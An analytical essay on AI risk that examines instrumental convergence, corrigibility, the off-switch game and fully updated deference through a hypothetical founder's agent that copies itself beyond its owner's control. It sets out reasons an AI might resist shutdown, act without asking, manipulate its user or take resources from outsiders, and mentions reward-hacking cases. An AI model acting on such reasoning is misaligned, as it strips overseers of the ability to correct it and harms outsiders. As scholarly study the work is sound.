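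Many human wishes also sound modest but are open-ended. "Keep my children safe" sets no limit on how much safety is enough or how long it should last. A parent with ordinary abilities takes precautions such as buying a bicycle helmet, but a superhuman agent with the same wish could keep finding ways to reduce risk for as long as the children and their descendants lived, and might treat other people's freedom as a hazard.

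### King Midas and the interests a wish leaves out

A wish can also do harm because of what it omits. In the Greek myth, King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and even his bread does. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the story to describe what happens when people give a powerful machine an objective that leaves out something they care about. Russell argues that if the objective covers only some of the variables the machine can affect, the machine will often push the others to extreme values, because doing so can usually advance the objective a little further.

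Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell built a mathematical model of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In the model, a person cares about *L* features of the world and would always like more of each, but gives a machine an objective that mentions only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*. Because all the features compete for the same limited resources, the machine can improve the ones in its objective by taking resources away from the others, and it continues until the omitted features are as low as they can go. The person may be better off at first, but under conditions specified in the paper, their overall welfare eventually falls without limit, even as the chosen features keep improving. The machine in the model has no need to protect itself or gain power over anyone, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention this work as an argument for catastrophic risk that doesn't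 rely on instrumental convergence.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also discuss two remedies. The person can keep revising the objective as problems appear, or the machine can hold the features that the objective omits near their original levels. Revision requires somebody who can correct the machine, so it isn't possible after an escape. Holding the omitted features steady could still work, but only if the developers built it in before the escape.

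In this model, the omitted features matter to the person who gave the objective. A user-aligned AI ought to handle that case fairly well, because it tries to do what its user wants rather than follow the instruction literally, and Midas clearly wanted to keep eating. Interests that are missing from the user's wishes are harder to handle. If the founder has no opinion about the people who fish downstream from the company's factory, those people won't benefit from the AI understanding the founder better.

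Outsiders are partly protected because they have the same needs as the founder. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that humans need very specific conditions to flourish, so most large changes to the world would be bad for them. An agent serving the founder therefore has a reason to keep the air breathable and the climate tolerable, which benefits everyone else too. It has no comparable reason to protect other people's land, savings or jobs. A sufficiently capable agent might also find it easier to give the founder a pleasant sealed estate than to look after a whole planet.

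Midas was luckier than the founder might be. Dionysus, the god who had granted the wish, let him wash it off in a river.

### An illustration with two shares

An invented example shows how capability and intent work together. Suppose the user and the outsiders start with 50 units of resources each. The AI can move resources between them but can't create any. If *x* is the user's share and *y* is the outsiders' share, then *x* + *y* = 100, and the AI maximizes

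√*x* + *w*√*y*.

The square roots mean that an extra unit matters less to someone who already has a lot. The number *w* is the weight the AI gives to outsiders, which it adopts from its user. If *w* is 0, outsiders don't count, and if *w* is 1, they count as much as the user does.

If nothing limits the AI, it moves resources to the user until the user's gain from one more unit equals the outsiders' loss multiplied by *w*. This happens when 1/(2√*x*) = *w*/(2√*y*), or *y* = *w*²*x*. The outsiders then have 100*w*²/(1 + *w*²) units. If *w* is 0.1, the AI moves about 49 units and leaves the outsiders with about 1. A weaker AI with the same objective that can move only 5 units leaves them with 45.

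| Weight *w* given to outsiders | Outsiders' share if the AI can move 5 units | Outsiders' share if the AI can move 50 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 45 | about 1 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 45 | about 45 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 55 | 80 |

"Whatever the intent" is too strong, because capability determines the size of the change but intent determines its direction. If the weight *w* is 1, the AI moves nothing, however capable it is, and if *w* is 2, more capability is good for outsiders. Intent also determines where a capable AI stops, so a weight of 0.5 leaves outsiders with twenty times as much as a weight of 0.1.

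While the AI is weak, however, it is hard to tell how much weight it gives outsiders. An AI that can move only 5 units leaves outsiders with 45 whether it gives them nearly as much weight as its user or none at all. The difference appears only when the AI can do more, and by then it may be too late to change the weight. Watching how a weaker version treats outsiders may therefore be a poor way to predict how a superhuman AI will treat them.

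The result also depends on how much the user gains from having more. The square roots favor outsiders because they make each extra unit worth less than the last. If extra units never lost their value, the AI would maximize *x* + *wy*, and any weight below 1 would make it move everything it could. Even with a weight of 0.9, outsiders would end up with nothing once the AI could move 50 units. If instead the user wants 60 units and has no use for more, the AI moves 10 units and stops, and making it more capable does no further harm. Replacing an open-ended wish with a limited one can therefore help outsiders a great deal, even if the user cares no more about them than before.

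The least realistic assumption is probably that the total never grows. With a weight of 0.1, the AI gives outsiders about one unit in every 101, so they would still have their original 50 units if the total grew to 5,050, about fifty times its starting size. The user would then have 5,000 units, and nobody else would be materially poorer. People who expect superintelligence to bring enormous growth might find that plausible. If the weight is 0, outsiders get nothing, however much the total grows.

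*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) models the economy as a "jungle", in which stronger agents can take resources from weaker ones. In the model, a user switches on an AI with its own objective, such as making paperclips. The user loses everything if the AI becomes stronger than the user and wants more than it could get from people who are no stronger than the user. In the example with two shares, the user gains instead, because the AI gives the user full weight. The AI's loyalty therefore matters greatly to the user, but outsiders may lose almost as much either way.

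### Why a loyal superintelligence might still absorb power

Aguirre makes a different argument in *Control Inversion* (2025), about control rather than resources. He argues that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, it will increasingly absorb power instead of giving it to its owner, as people usually expect technology to do. He gives three reasons. Trying to control a superintelligence would put humans in conflict with something faster and more strategic than they are. Competition and economic pressure would lead companies and countries to delegate more and more to it. And even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would differ so much from humans in speed, complexity and depth of thought that human control would be impossible or meaningless.

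The claim about perfect alignment matters most here, because it allows that the founder's agent might be completely loyal. Aguirre illustrates it with a human chief executive whose rapidly growing company runs at fifty times the executive's own speed. More than two weeks pass at the company while the executive sleeps for eight hours, and a year there feels to the executive like about a week.

This can go wrong even if the staff are loyal. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, a newsletter about AI research, describes how the company would develop well-meaning ways to work around its leader so that it could operate in real time. If a decision about a supplier is needed today and the executive won't finish reading the question until tomorrow, a sensible deputy will make it. After a while there are procedures for this, and the executive mostly receives summaries of what has already happened. Clark,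 who works at the AI company Anthropic, finds the analogy quite persuasive.

The analogy of the slow executive is persuasive about day-to-day decisions. The founder couldn't approve each of an agent's choices without making the agent almost useless, and competitors with faster procedures would soon overtake the company. But a slow executive might still be able to set broad aims, forbid certain kinds of conduct or close the company down. Shareholders and heads of state routinely direct organizations whose work they can't follow in detail, partly because they can rely on auditors, courts and journalists who work at the same speed as the organization. For a superintelligence, those overseers would probably have to be other AI systems. The summary of *Control Inversion* also lists diverging goals among the executive's problems, along with speed and limits on information, and a company whose goals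 never diverged from the executive's would be a less worrying example.

Humans could lose control of an AI without suffering a catastrophe. If the staff always decide as the executive would have wanted, the executive has lost power but might be satisfied with the results. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), a book-length essay, partly acknowledges this. It argues that many dangers, including mass unemployment, new weapons and war between countries that fear being left behind, would remain even if developers learned to make advanced AI reliably do what humans want. But about life under a superintelligence it concedes that "perhaps it would treat us well, perhaps not". How the AI treats people depends on its aims, so capability alone doesn't settle it. Aguirre is more confident that the future would belong to the AI rather than to humans. That would be a catastrophe to anyone who thinks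 humanity must not permanently lose its say over its future, even if everybody were comfortable.

*Control Inversion* also challenges a premise behind fears of a human dictator with an obedient AI. The Future of Life Institute newsletter that announced it, *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025), presents it as correcting the assumption that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain unprecedented power and wealth. If Aguirre is right, someone who used superintelligence to stage a coup would soon be as powerless as the coup's victims.

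*ASI existential risk* (2025), by Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute, agrees that capability is the main problem. Nielsen argues that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it will give people, and how easily they could then create dangerous technologies, more than whether a rogue system escapes control. Nielsen therefore thinks that people who find a rogue AI implausible are wrong to dismiss the whole risk, and that much alignment research brings catastrophic capabilities closer. Aguirre, by contrast, expects AI to take power away from people. Both could be right, since a moderately superhuman AI might make its user dangerously powerful for a few years before a later version took that power away.

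### Objections to instrumental convergence

Sharadin argues that if promoting a goal means making success more likely, which is the natural definition, then we have to say what the action is being compared with. Suppose somebody warns that Brett has a reason to cook and eat people, whatever his goals are. This sounds terrible until the speaker adds "rather than cooking and eating poison". Almost anyone has a reason to prefer the first to the second, but Brett will almost never face that choice, so the warning doesn't tell us whether he is dangerous.

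Sharadin thinks the same is true of resources. Acquiring extreme amounts rather than none would help with almost any goal, but superintelligent agents will rarely face that choice. The worrying claim is that extreme amounts help more than moderate ones, and the stick of gum example shows this is false for many goals.

For open-ended goals, Sharadin replies that having something is different from pursuing it. Sharadin would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them. Pursuing extreme resources is difficult and can fail disastrously, so an agent might do better with a moderate aim even if its goal has no limit. For example, a founder's agent that tried to take over the world's energy supply might provoke armies everywhere and also lose the market.

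Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a sufficiently superior AI would give up little to gain power. They also expect developers to build AI with open-ended goals because they have strong incentives to do so. And they point out that an agent can pursue its goal in the best way and also gain power. Drinking water may be the most important thing a person does to stay alive, but this is little evidence that the person won't also see a doctor. An AI that can do many things at once could run the founder's business very well while gathering power.

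A related objection is that AI might not pursue goals consistently, but instead act on a collection of habits from training that apply in different situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that any AI general enough to deserve the name could plan, and that by planning it would learn that power is useful. Even an AI that ran on habits could seek power, because training rewards useful habits. They accept that such systems, or systems with limited goals, may be less prone to extreme behavior, though this still needs testing in complex environments.

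Gallow uses decision theory to consider a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. For any two acts in a one-off decision, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. If it has three options, such as shutting down, carrying on quietly and seizing power, it has at least a one in four chance of choosing each. That would be a fairly good chance of shutdown, but also a terrible risk of a coup. However, the guaranteed minimum halves with each added option, and a real agent would have thousands of options.

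An agent with random desires is somewhat more likely to choose acts with predictable consequences, to keep its desires as they are, and to choose acts that lead to further choices. To see why it favors further choices, suppose the agent can take one prize in ten days, with a different prize on offer each day. Only one of the ten prizes requires it to act on the first day, so it will probably wait. The theorem about power relies on much the same counting.

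Gallow doubts that these tendencies make a catastrophe likely. An agent that prefers to face more choices may still risk its own survival. Suppose it can either take a safe option that leaves it no further choices, or play Russian roulette and face the same decision again if it lives. The tendency toward more choices favors roulette. A world without people might also offer fewer choices, since agents are always forcing decisions on one another. And one outcome can be more likely than another but still unlikely. People who pick a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they hardly ever choose either.

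Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung respond only in a footnote. They note that Gallow deals mostly with one-off decisions, whereas dangerous behavior would probably involve a series of them, and that Gallow's discussion of such series doesn't fundamentally contradict instrumental convergence. That is true, since Gallow finds that an agent will often protect its desires and keep its options open, but it doesn't answer Gallow's doubts about whether those tendencies would lead the agent to harm people.

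Even the tendency to protect one's desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. On this view, an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to pursue any goal it still has, so a perfectly rational agent could let its founder change its goals.

### What survives of the claim

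Gallow's analysis of random desires is a poor guide to an AI that serves one person, because that AI's desires come from a human being. This is partly reassuring, since most people care about others to some extent and many of their wishes are limited, like wanting a quart of milk. But people also want land, energy, money and influence, which other people already have and want to keep. An agent with alien desires might have no use for any of these.

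The claim that almost any goal would lead a superintelligence to take everything it can is therefore hard to defend. The objections do not refute the narrower claim that an agent has a strong reason to take resources from outsiders if its goal keeps benefiting from more of them, if outsiders hold them or could interfere, and if taking them sacrifices little that the agent values. The founder's instruction meets the first two conditions rather well. Market leadership depends on staying ahead of rivals, so no fixed amount of resources is enough while the rivals are growing too, and the rivals would interfere if they could.

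Capability makes the most difference to the drawbacks of an action. Sharadin's reasons for settling for moderate wealth are that pursuing more is difficult and might end in disaster, and these reasons weaken as an agent becomes better at it. But Gallow points out that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can tell how large the drawbacks are without knowing the agent's desires. For a user-aligned AI, they include whatever its user would mind. Greater capability can reduce the effort and the risk of failure almost to nothing, but it can't make the founder mind less about ruining a competitor's employees. What happens to those employees therefore depends more on how much the founder minds as the agent becomes more capable.

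## The view that obedience to a user is itself a safeguard

Few founders could list in advance everything they would object to. They may not have to if the agent keeps following their instructions, because they can object to any plan as it comes up and cancel the task if they dislike where it is going. Some people therefore think an AI that obeys one person is much safer than a misaligned one, and much less likely to escape.

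### Why a loyal AI should not escape

Nearly everyone who owns a powerful machine wants to be able to stop it. A company's founder, for example, wants the company to lead its market, but also wants to hear about problems, change course later and have the last word. A dynamically aligned agent tries to satisfy all of the founder's current wishes. On this view, the agent wouldn't copy itself to machines the founder can't control, because that would go against several of those wishes. If it did, that would be good evidence that it wasn't aligned with the founder.

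An agent with copies on distant machines hasn't necessarily escaped either. If every copy still stops when the founder sends a message, the agent remains under the founder's sole control.

There are a few ways around the contradiction. The founder might not want to keep the power to stop the agent, and might even give it up on purpose so that rivals see no point in making threats. The founder might also die, leaving nobody who can correct the agent, even though it has done nothing wrong. Another possibility is that the founder's wishes conflict. *Intent alignment seems incoherent* argues that a person is a mess of competing urges, so it is unclear what an AI aligned with someone's "intent" would do. This is a fair worry about many decisions, but less so about whether the agent should stop when told to. The founder may be unsure about selling the company and still be sure about that.

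Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, defends a broad version of this view, in which a corrigible AI helps its users find and fix its mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in effective control. The agent does what its user would currently prefer, instead of pursuing a long-term goal on the user's behalf. It turns off when the user presses the off button because the user prefers that. The usual argument that agents protect their goals is much weaker here, since most users would prefer that the agent not protect its goals.

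Christiano also thinks this should be fairly easy for an AI to learn. The founder's agent would need only a crude understanding of the founder to know that the founder wants it to stop when told and doesn't want it to lie, whereas it would need a detailed one to know whether to buy a rival or undercut it. A smarter agent should be better at predicting such preferences.

A corrigible agent might help to correct small errors in its version of the founder's long-term values, because it knows the founder would want them fixed. An agent that pursues a slightly wrong version of those values has reason to keep that version and pass it on to any successor it builds. Christiano calls the set of starting points from which correction works a broad "basin of attraction", and compares aiming for it to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam.

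But an AI might accept correction only because it shares the user's long-term values and thinks correction serves those values. Christiano considers this arrangement fragile, because a slight difference in values would make the AI and its user adversaries. The founder's agent in the original example has the same weakness, since its goal is market leadership and it accepts the founder's authority only while doing so helps it reach that goal.

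Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment, worries that an AI could seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then reconsider corrigibility once it is more intelligent and do something extreme. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the AI reasons, rather than being a principle it examines. He concedes that corrigibility learned in training may fail in unfamiliar situations, as with anything else the AI learns. The AI's first real chance to escape would be unfamiliar, because developers can only simulate it beforehand.

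### Obedience as a step towards value alignment

In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Seth Herd (2024) makes a narrower proposal that is closer to how companies already train AI. Herd describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose central goal is to do what its user says, and which checks first when it might have misunderstood. Herd compares it to a good employee who, if told to sell more of one product, doesn't do it by ruining the sales of another. If the boss wants a European division, the employee doesn't commit the whole budget before the boss has seen a plan, or turn off the phone so that the boss can't interrupt. By this standard, an agent that copies itself out of the founder's reach is not acting like a good employee, because the founder can no longer interrupt it.

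Obedience is attractive because nobody has to settle what is good for people in general before switching the AI on. Its users can tell it to be honest, ask how it would interpret various orders, and rebuild it if they don't like the answers. They can repeat this as it becomes more capable, and eventually use it to help work out value alignment. It would only have to stay obedient until they could build an AI that is safe without being obedient.

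This plan needs time, and Herd assumes there will be months or years between AI that roughly matches people and AI that far surpasses them, accepting that the plan might be unworkable otherwise. It also depends on users taking the last step. The founder would have to use an AI that always obeys to build one that sometimes refuses, giving up a great deal of power when the founder has the most. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that solving intent alignment before alignment with democratically chosen values could even increase the risk of catastrophe. Herd isn't far from this view, and thinks the most likely outcome is that the technical side of alignment succeeds but society fails.

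*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a 2025 essay, is more hopeful about the technical side. It suggests that developers need only an AI they can trust with research that would take an expert a year. That AI could build one they can trust with two-year projects, and so on, so no system would have to align one vastly smarter than itself. Critics in the comments thought this assumed what it had to prove. They pointed out that Anthropic's Claude still cheated on hour-long programming tasks, and recalled an experiment in which a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it were holding a ball because that fooled the people grading it. A program can often check whether code works, but it is much harder to check whether a change to an AI will make it more obedient in situations nobody has tried.

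Herd later found a problem with the simplest form of obedience. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* explains that developers train AI to carry out the last instruction it received. A new instruction could prevent it from finishing, so an AI that cares only about the current one has a reason to stop its user from giving another. Herd's first repair is to make the AI care more about the next instruction than the current one. But an AI that is switched off can't follow the next instruction, so it now has a reason to avoid shutdown. The second repair is to rank the AI's goals. It should shut down if told to, otherwise stay open to new instructions, and only then carry out the last instruction, which for the founder's agent would be to achieve market leadership. Herd admits that this feels like a clumsy hack, though current models can already handle several goals in order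 of priority.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for a way to give the AI its own reason to leave the off switch alone, and found one in its uncertainty about what people want. In their model, a robot is considering an action that is worth an amount *U* to a human. *U* may be positive or negative. The robot wants whatever is best for the human, but it doesn't know what *U* is. It has three options:

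- It can act at once without giving the human a say, so the human gets *U*.
- It can switch itself off, so the human gets 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

In the simplest version, the human always makes the right choice, allowing the action if *U* is positive and stopping it if *U* is negative.

Suppose the founder's agent is considering buying a struggling supplier. It believes the deal has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the founder and a 40% chance of costing the founder 20.

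| | If the deal is good (60%) | If the deal is bad (40%) | Average for the founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the founder | +10 | 0 | +6 |

The agent does best by asking. The same reasoning works for any beliefs about *U*. If the founder decides, the result is *U* when *U* is positive and 0 otherwise, which mathematicians write as max(*U*, 0). This is never less than *U* and never less than 0, so its average can't be less than the average of either. With E standing for the average over everything the agent thinks possible,

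E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

The left side is the value the agent expects from asking the founder, and the right side is the most it can expect without asking. The agent never expects to do worse by leaving the founder in charge, and it expects to do better if it thinks the action could turn out to be good or bad.

The gain from asking shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. If it is certain that the deal is good, acting and asking are both worth 10, so it has no reason to ask. If the founder sometimes makes mistakes, asking is then worth less than acting. The table shows how often the founder can choose wrongly, in either direction, before asking stops being the agent's best option.

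| Agent's confidence that the deal is good | Gain from asking a founder who never errs | Founder's error rate at which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 2 | 18% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100% | 0 | any error at all |

An unsure agent will defer to a founder whose decisions are hardly better than a coin toss, but an agent that is nearly sure will not defer to an ordinary person. Sometimes people would want an agent not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let its passenger switch it off. A superhuman agent might come to regard the founder much like that toddler.

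In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2025) shows that even a small chance of being misled by its user's answer can give an AI reason to act without asking. In his example, an assistant is 90% sure its user would like an expensive hotel. The user stands to gain far more from a good booking than to lose from a bad one, so the assistant does better to book without asking if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that the answer will mislead it. That is a low threshold, since people mumble, lie and deceive themselves about what they want. Neth also points out that the argument for asking depends on the AI maximizing expected utility and being certain it will revise its beliefs correctly. An AI that pays special attention to the worst case might prefer not to learn more, because the evidence could be misleading.

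Designers could try to keep the AI unsure, but this makes it less useful. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), an AI that is too uncertain has a strong incentive to wait for its user and becomes too inefficient to be much help. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the AI can choose from. An AI running a large company would have many possible actions, and a founder with impatient competitors might ask for a more confident AI.

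### What happens when the AI has nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the AI can learn about the founder's wishes only by letting the founder decide. A real agent would have other sources. It could disable the switch, read ten years of the founder's email and work out whether the founder would like the deal. If it could learn the answer with certainty this way, the plan would be worth 6 to the founder, the same as asking a founder who never errs. If the founder chooses wrongly 5% of the time, asking is worth only 5.3, and the agent does better by reading the email.

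This is the basis of an objection called fully updated deference. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an AI that is unsure of its goal may do better to avoid shutdown, learn all it can by observing people, and then pursue the goal itself. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still unsure.

If the agent learns correctly what the founder wants, the founder may not lose much. The danger is greater if the agent learns by a faulty rule and settles on the wrong answer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. People try to persuade it to shut down by arguing that they know the color and it doesn't. It asks them for the color, and once they tell it, it no longer needs them.

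The post also includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game. Russell argues that an AI could become sure of something so wrong only if its designers had ruled out the truth from the start. He says that if its final idea of what people want were off by only 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of the benefit, which is probably far more than they could achieve alone. He adds that continuing to observe is also an action, so the AI should ask permission to do it unless observing is sure to be harmless. Yudkowsky replies that an AI will stop asking once it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain, and that any learning rule people currently know how to state would end up far from human values.

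On his blog, Scott Alexander says he thinks the disagreement depends on whether the AI could form a wrong picture that nobody can correct. Russell's point about small errors helps only if a small error in the AI's picture leads to a small loss, whereas King Midas's small error led to a large one.

Another reply is closer to Christiano's position. In the game, the founder values the off switch only because it prevents bad deals, but most people also like having the last word. Suppose any action the agent takes without asking is worth 3 less to the founder for this reason. Even if the agent is certain that the deal is worth 10, acting alone gives the founder 7, while asking gives 10. As the agent gets to know the founder better, it becomes clearer that it should ask.

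I find no wish for control on the founder's part in the original game, and such a wish would have to be very strong to make the agent safe. If the agent is certain that the founder is about to turn down a deal worth 50, asking gives the founder nothing and acting alone gives 47. An agent that weighs the wish for control against the founder's other wishes will override it when enough is at stake, and a superhuman agent may often find that this is so.

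*Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 conference paper, tries to remove this trade-off. It describes a way to modify nearly any goal so that the AI accepts changes to it, without making the AI worse at its task. The method uses the AI's predictions of the reward it would get if it could prevent changes to its goal at no cost. If the AI can count on that reward anyway, it gains nothing by preventing a change.

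### Whom the off switch protects

So far, only the founder could lose from the agent's deal. Suppose other people would also lose 100 if the agent bought the supplier, because it would close a factory that a town depends on.

| | Average for the founder | Average for outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | −100 | −102 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the founder | +6 | −60 | −54 |

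A founder who cares about nobody else still approves the deal whenever it is worth 10, which is 60% of the time. Outsiders do better than if the agent acted without asking, but only because the founder sometimes has selfish reasons to refuse. As the agent gets better at finding deals that suit the founder, the founder refuses fewer of them, and the average loss to outsiders approaches 100.

A little concern for outsiders would be enough for the founder to refuse this deal. If the founder gives outsiders a weight *w*, the deal is worth 10 − 100*w*, so the founder refuses it if *w* is more than 0.1. But if the founder stood to gain 90, *w* would have to be more than 0.9. The founder also has to know about the harm to the town, and an agent that gives outsiders no weight of its own has no reason to mention it unless the founder would want to know.

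The town is unprotected because only the founder has a switch. None of this contradicts the mathematics. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the human in their model could represent all of humanity, in which case the switch would protect everyone, and they leave the case of a second human to later work.

### Whether users would refuse to cause a catastrophe

Outsiders might not need much protection if hardly anybody wants a catastrophe. That assumption is most plausible for extinction, and *We're all in this together* expresses the hope that even rival countries could cooperate to prevent it. The assumption is less plausible for catastrophes that somebody would enjoy, such as one person ruling over everyone else.

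Decent people may not be safe with that much power either. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes a "god emperor test", which an AI passes if it would keep democratic institutions in charge even if it could have absolute power. The author thinks most humans would fail, including ethical ones, and remembers a seemingly kind college friend who had much the same plans for humanity as the utilitarian imagined by AI Impacts.

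A user can also cause a catastrophe without choosing one. If outsiders own 10,000 units in total, a hundred deals like the one that closed the factory would leave them with nothing and the founder 1,000 units better off, even though each deal the founder approved would be a fairly ordinary acquisition.

The founder's approval may be a weak safeguard if the agent is very persuasive. Neth notes that a proposal could change what the user wants, and that an AI might have an incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy. A founder who dislikes being manipulated has some protection, because a user-aligned agent would take that dislike into account. But manipulation is not always easy to distinguish from excellent advice, and the founder would be relying on the agent to tell them apart.

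If many people each own a powerful AI that obeys them, one owner with bad intentions may be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if most owners mean well.

### Whether obedient AIs would keep one another in check

The founder might not be the only person with an obedient AI. There could be a hundred, belonging to governments, companies and rich individuals, with none holding more than a fifth of the total power. If the founder's agent set out to ruin everyone else, the other ninety-nine owners would have good reason to stop it. AIs that could accurately predict who would win a fight might also avoid fighting, since the weaker side could concede in advance and both could agree on a less wasteful plan.

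Such agreements depend on trust, which is harder to establish between obedient AIs. In the discussion of *Corrigibility*, one reader points out that if people can override any commitment their AI makes, another AI can't trust it more than it trusts its owner. The founder's agent could sign a truce on Monday, intending to keep it, and the founder could order it to attack on Tuesday. If an AI were to enforce a treaty between two owners, neither owner could have the power to correct it, and a reply in the same discussion calls this a big reason such an AI seems scary. The reply suggests giving that power to some kind of court, but then somebody has to set it up and decide who controls it. A balance among fully obedient AIs is therefore about as stable as their owners, and the owners can make it more stable only by giving up some of their control.

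The temptation to strike first would also remain. In another essay, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd concludes that even a few governments couldn't keep the peace indefinitely unless their AIs found ways of cooperating that nobody has yet thought of. Herd asked readers for better ideas and found none of their suggestions workable, but admitted that the subject wasn't really Herd's area.

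Even a stable balance of power among people with powerful AIs might protect only those people. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, the European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory, which reduced the risk that they would fight one another over it, but they invited no Africans. People without a powerful AI might fare no better than the Africans did if those who have one make peace with one another.

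The balance looks more useful against an escaped AI. If the founder's agent escaped, nearly every other owner would want to contain it, and they could start without agreeing on much else. But they would have to notice the escape in time and have AIs roughly as capable as the founder's. If the founder's agent was far ahead when it escaped, ninety-nine loyal but weaker AIs might not be enough.

### Whether somebody remains answerable

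An obedient AI acts for a person whom others can hold to account. If the founder's agent closes the factory, the town can sue the founder, the board can dismiss the founder and a legislature can change the law. A misaligned AI that acts for itself leaves people with nobody to bargain with or punish.

In the factory example, the law could restrain a founder who cares nothing for the town. If the founder expected to pay more than a tenth of the town's losses, they would refuse a deal worth 10, because the compensation would cost more than the deal brings in. The off switch would then protect outsiders as well as the founder, with no change to the agent.

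But this works only if other people can make the founder pay. If the founder expects to avoid paying half the time, the compensation has to be twice as large to have the same effect. A capable agent could make avoiding payment much easier by hiding the founder's part in the deal, winning the lawsuit or persuading politicians to weaken the law, and if it could defeat the police, nobody could hold the founder accountable.

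After an escape, punishing the founder wouldn't stop the agent. The founder might be sorry and order it to reopen the factory, but an agent that no longer took orders would keep winning customers for the company while the founder was in prison.

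## Whether misuse and loss of control are different risks

Most discussions of AI risk treat misuse by a person and an AI going wrong as separate problems. In ordinary misuse, a person does harm with an AI and the harm ends when somebody stops the person, so sending the founder to prison would make sense. Repairing the agent would make sense if it had simply gone wrong. An agent that follows one person's wishes after everyone has lost the ability to stop it doesn't fit neatly into either category.

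### How researchers sort the risks

People often divide AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe misuse as unethical use of AI, most clearly when it is malicious, and accidents as harm from systems that behave in unintended ways. They argue that this division misses risks that come from the situation people are in. Before the First World War, for example, interlocking railway timetables forced European governments to decide quickly whether to mobilize fully or not at all. On one prominent account, this contributed to the war, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

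Zwetsloot and Dafoe call this a structural perspective. A rough test is to imagine that one person had behaved differently. A misuse might not have happened if the attacker had been less malicious, or an accident if the engineer had been more careful, but a structural risk would remain about as high. By these definitions, the escape of the founder's agent looks like an accident, because the founder meant no harm and never asked for the copies. But if a dozen rivals were about to give their own agents the same instruction, a more careful founder would have made little difference, so the risk was also structural.

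Even a simple accident can have structural causes. Investigations of a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. For much the same reason, the founder's engineers might remove a step in which the agent asks for permission.

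*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the risks into four categories: malicious use, a race between companies or countries, accidents in the organizations that build AI, and rogue AIs that people can't control. The founder's agent probably belongs with the rogue AIs, since it gathers power as a means to its goal. But the founder may have given it so much freedom because competitors were doing the same, which would be an example of the race category.

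Misuse and loss of control overlap when somebody builds a dangerous agent on purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss this under malicious use, with ChaosGPT as their example, and again under rogue AIs, where they imagine a bad actor giving an AI ambitious goals and too little supervision. They say that their four sources of risk interact, so the overlap isn't a mistake, but someone counting the risks could count the same agent twice.

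*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 documents and classifies most of them by whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. It attributes 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35%, and the documents left the intent unclear for the rest.

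The founder's agent is hard to place in this scheme. Slattery and colleagues count a risk as intentional if it comes from an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. The agent expected to copy itself, but the founder didn't expect it to. It is also unclear whether the human or the AI caused the escape, since the founder gave the instruction and the agent chose the means. The scheme has an "other" category for risks that arise from humans and AI together, but that category also holds every risk whose cause is ambiguous or unspecified. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks come from interactions between humans and AI, and that existing lists rarely analyze them.

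They also sort the risks by type of harm. One category covers malicious actors, and another covers AI that acts against human goals or values, especially the goals of its designers or users. The founder's agent acts against its designers' goals but not its user's. A third category covers concentration of power among those who own powerful AI, which could apply to the founder whether or not the agent escapes.

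Google DeepMind's 2025 approach to AGI safety, by Shah and colleagues, also distinguishes misuse, misalignment and structural risks. Chin and colleagues, who cite it, note that misalignment is closely related to what people commonly call loss of control. The two are easy to equate when an AI escapes to pursue a goal that neither its makers nor its user wants. The founder's agent is misaligned if judged by its designers' intentions, but perhaps not if judged by the founder's.

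The table applies three of these schemes to different versions of the founder's story. Other readings are possible, especially in the last two rows.

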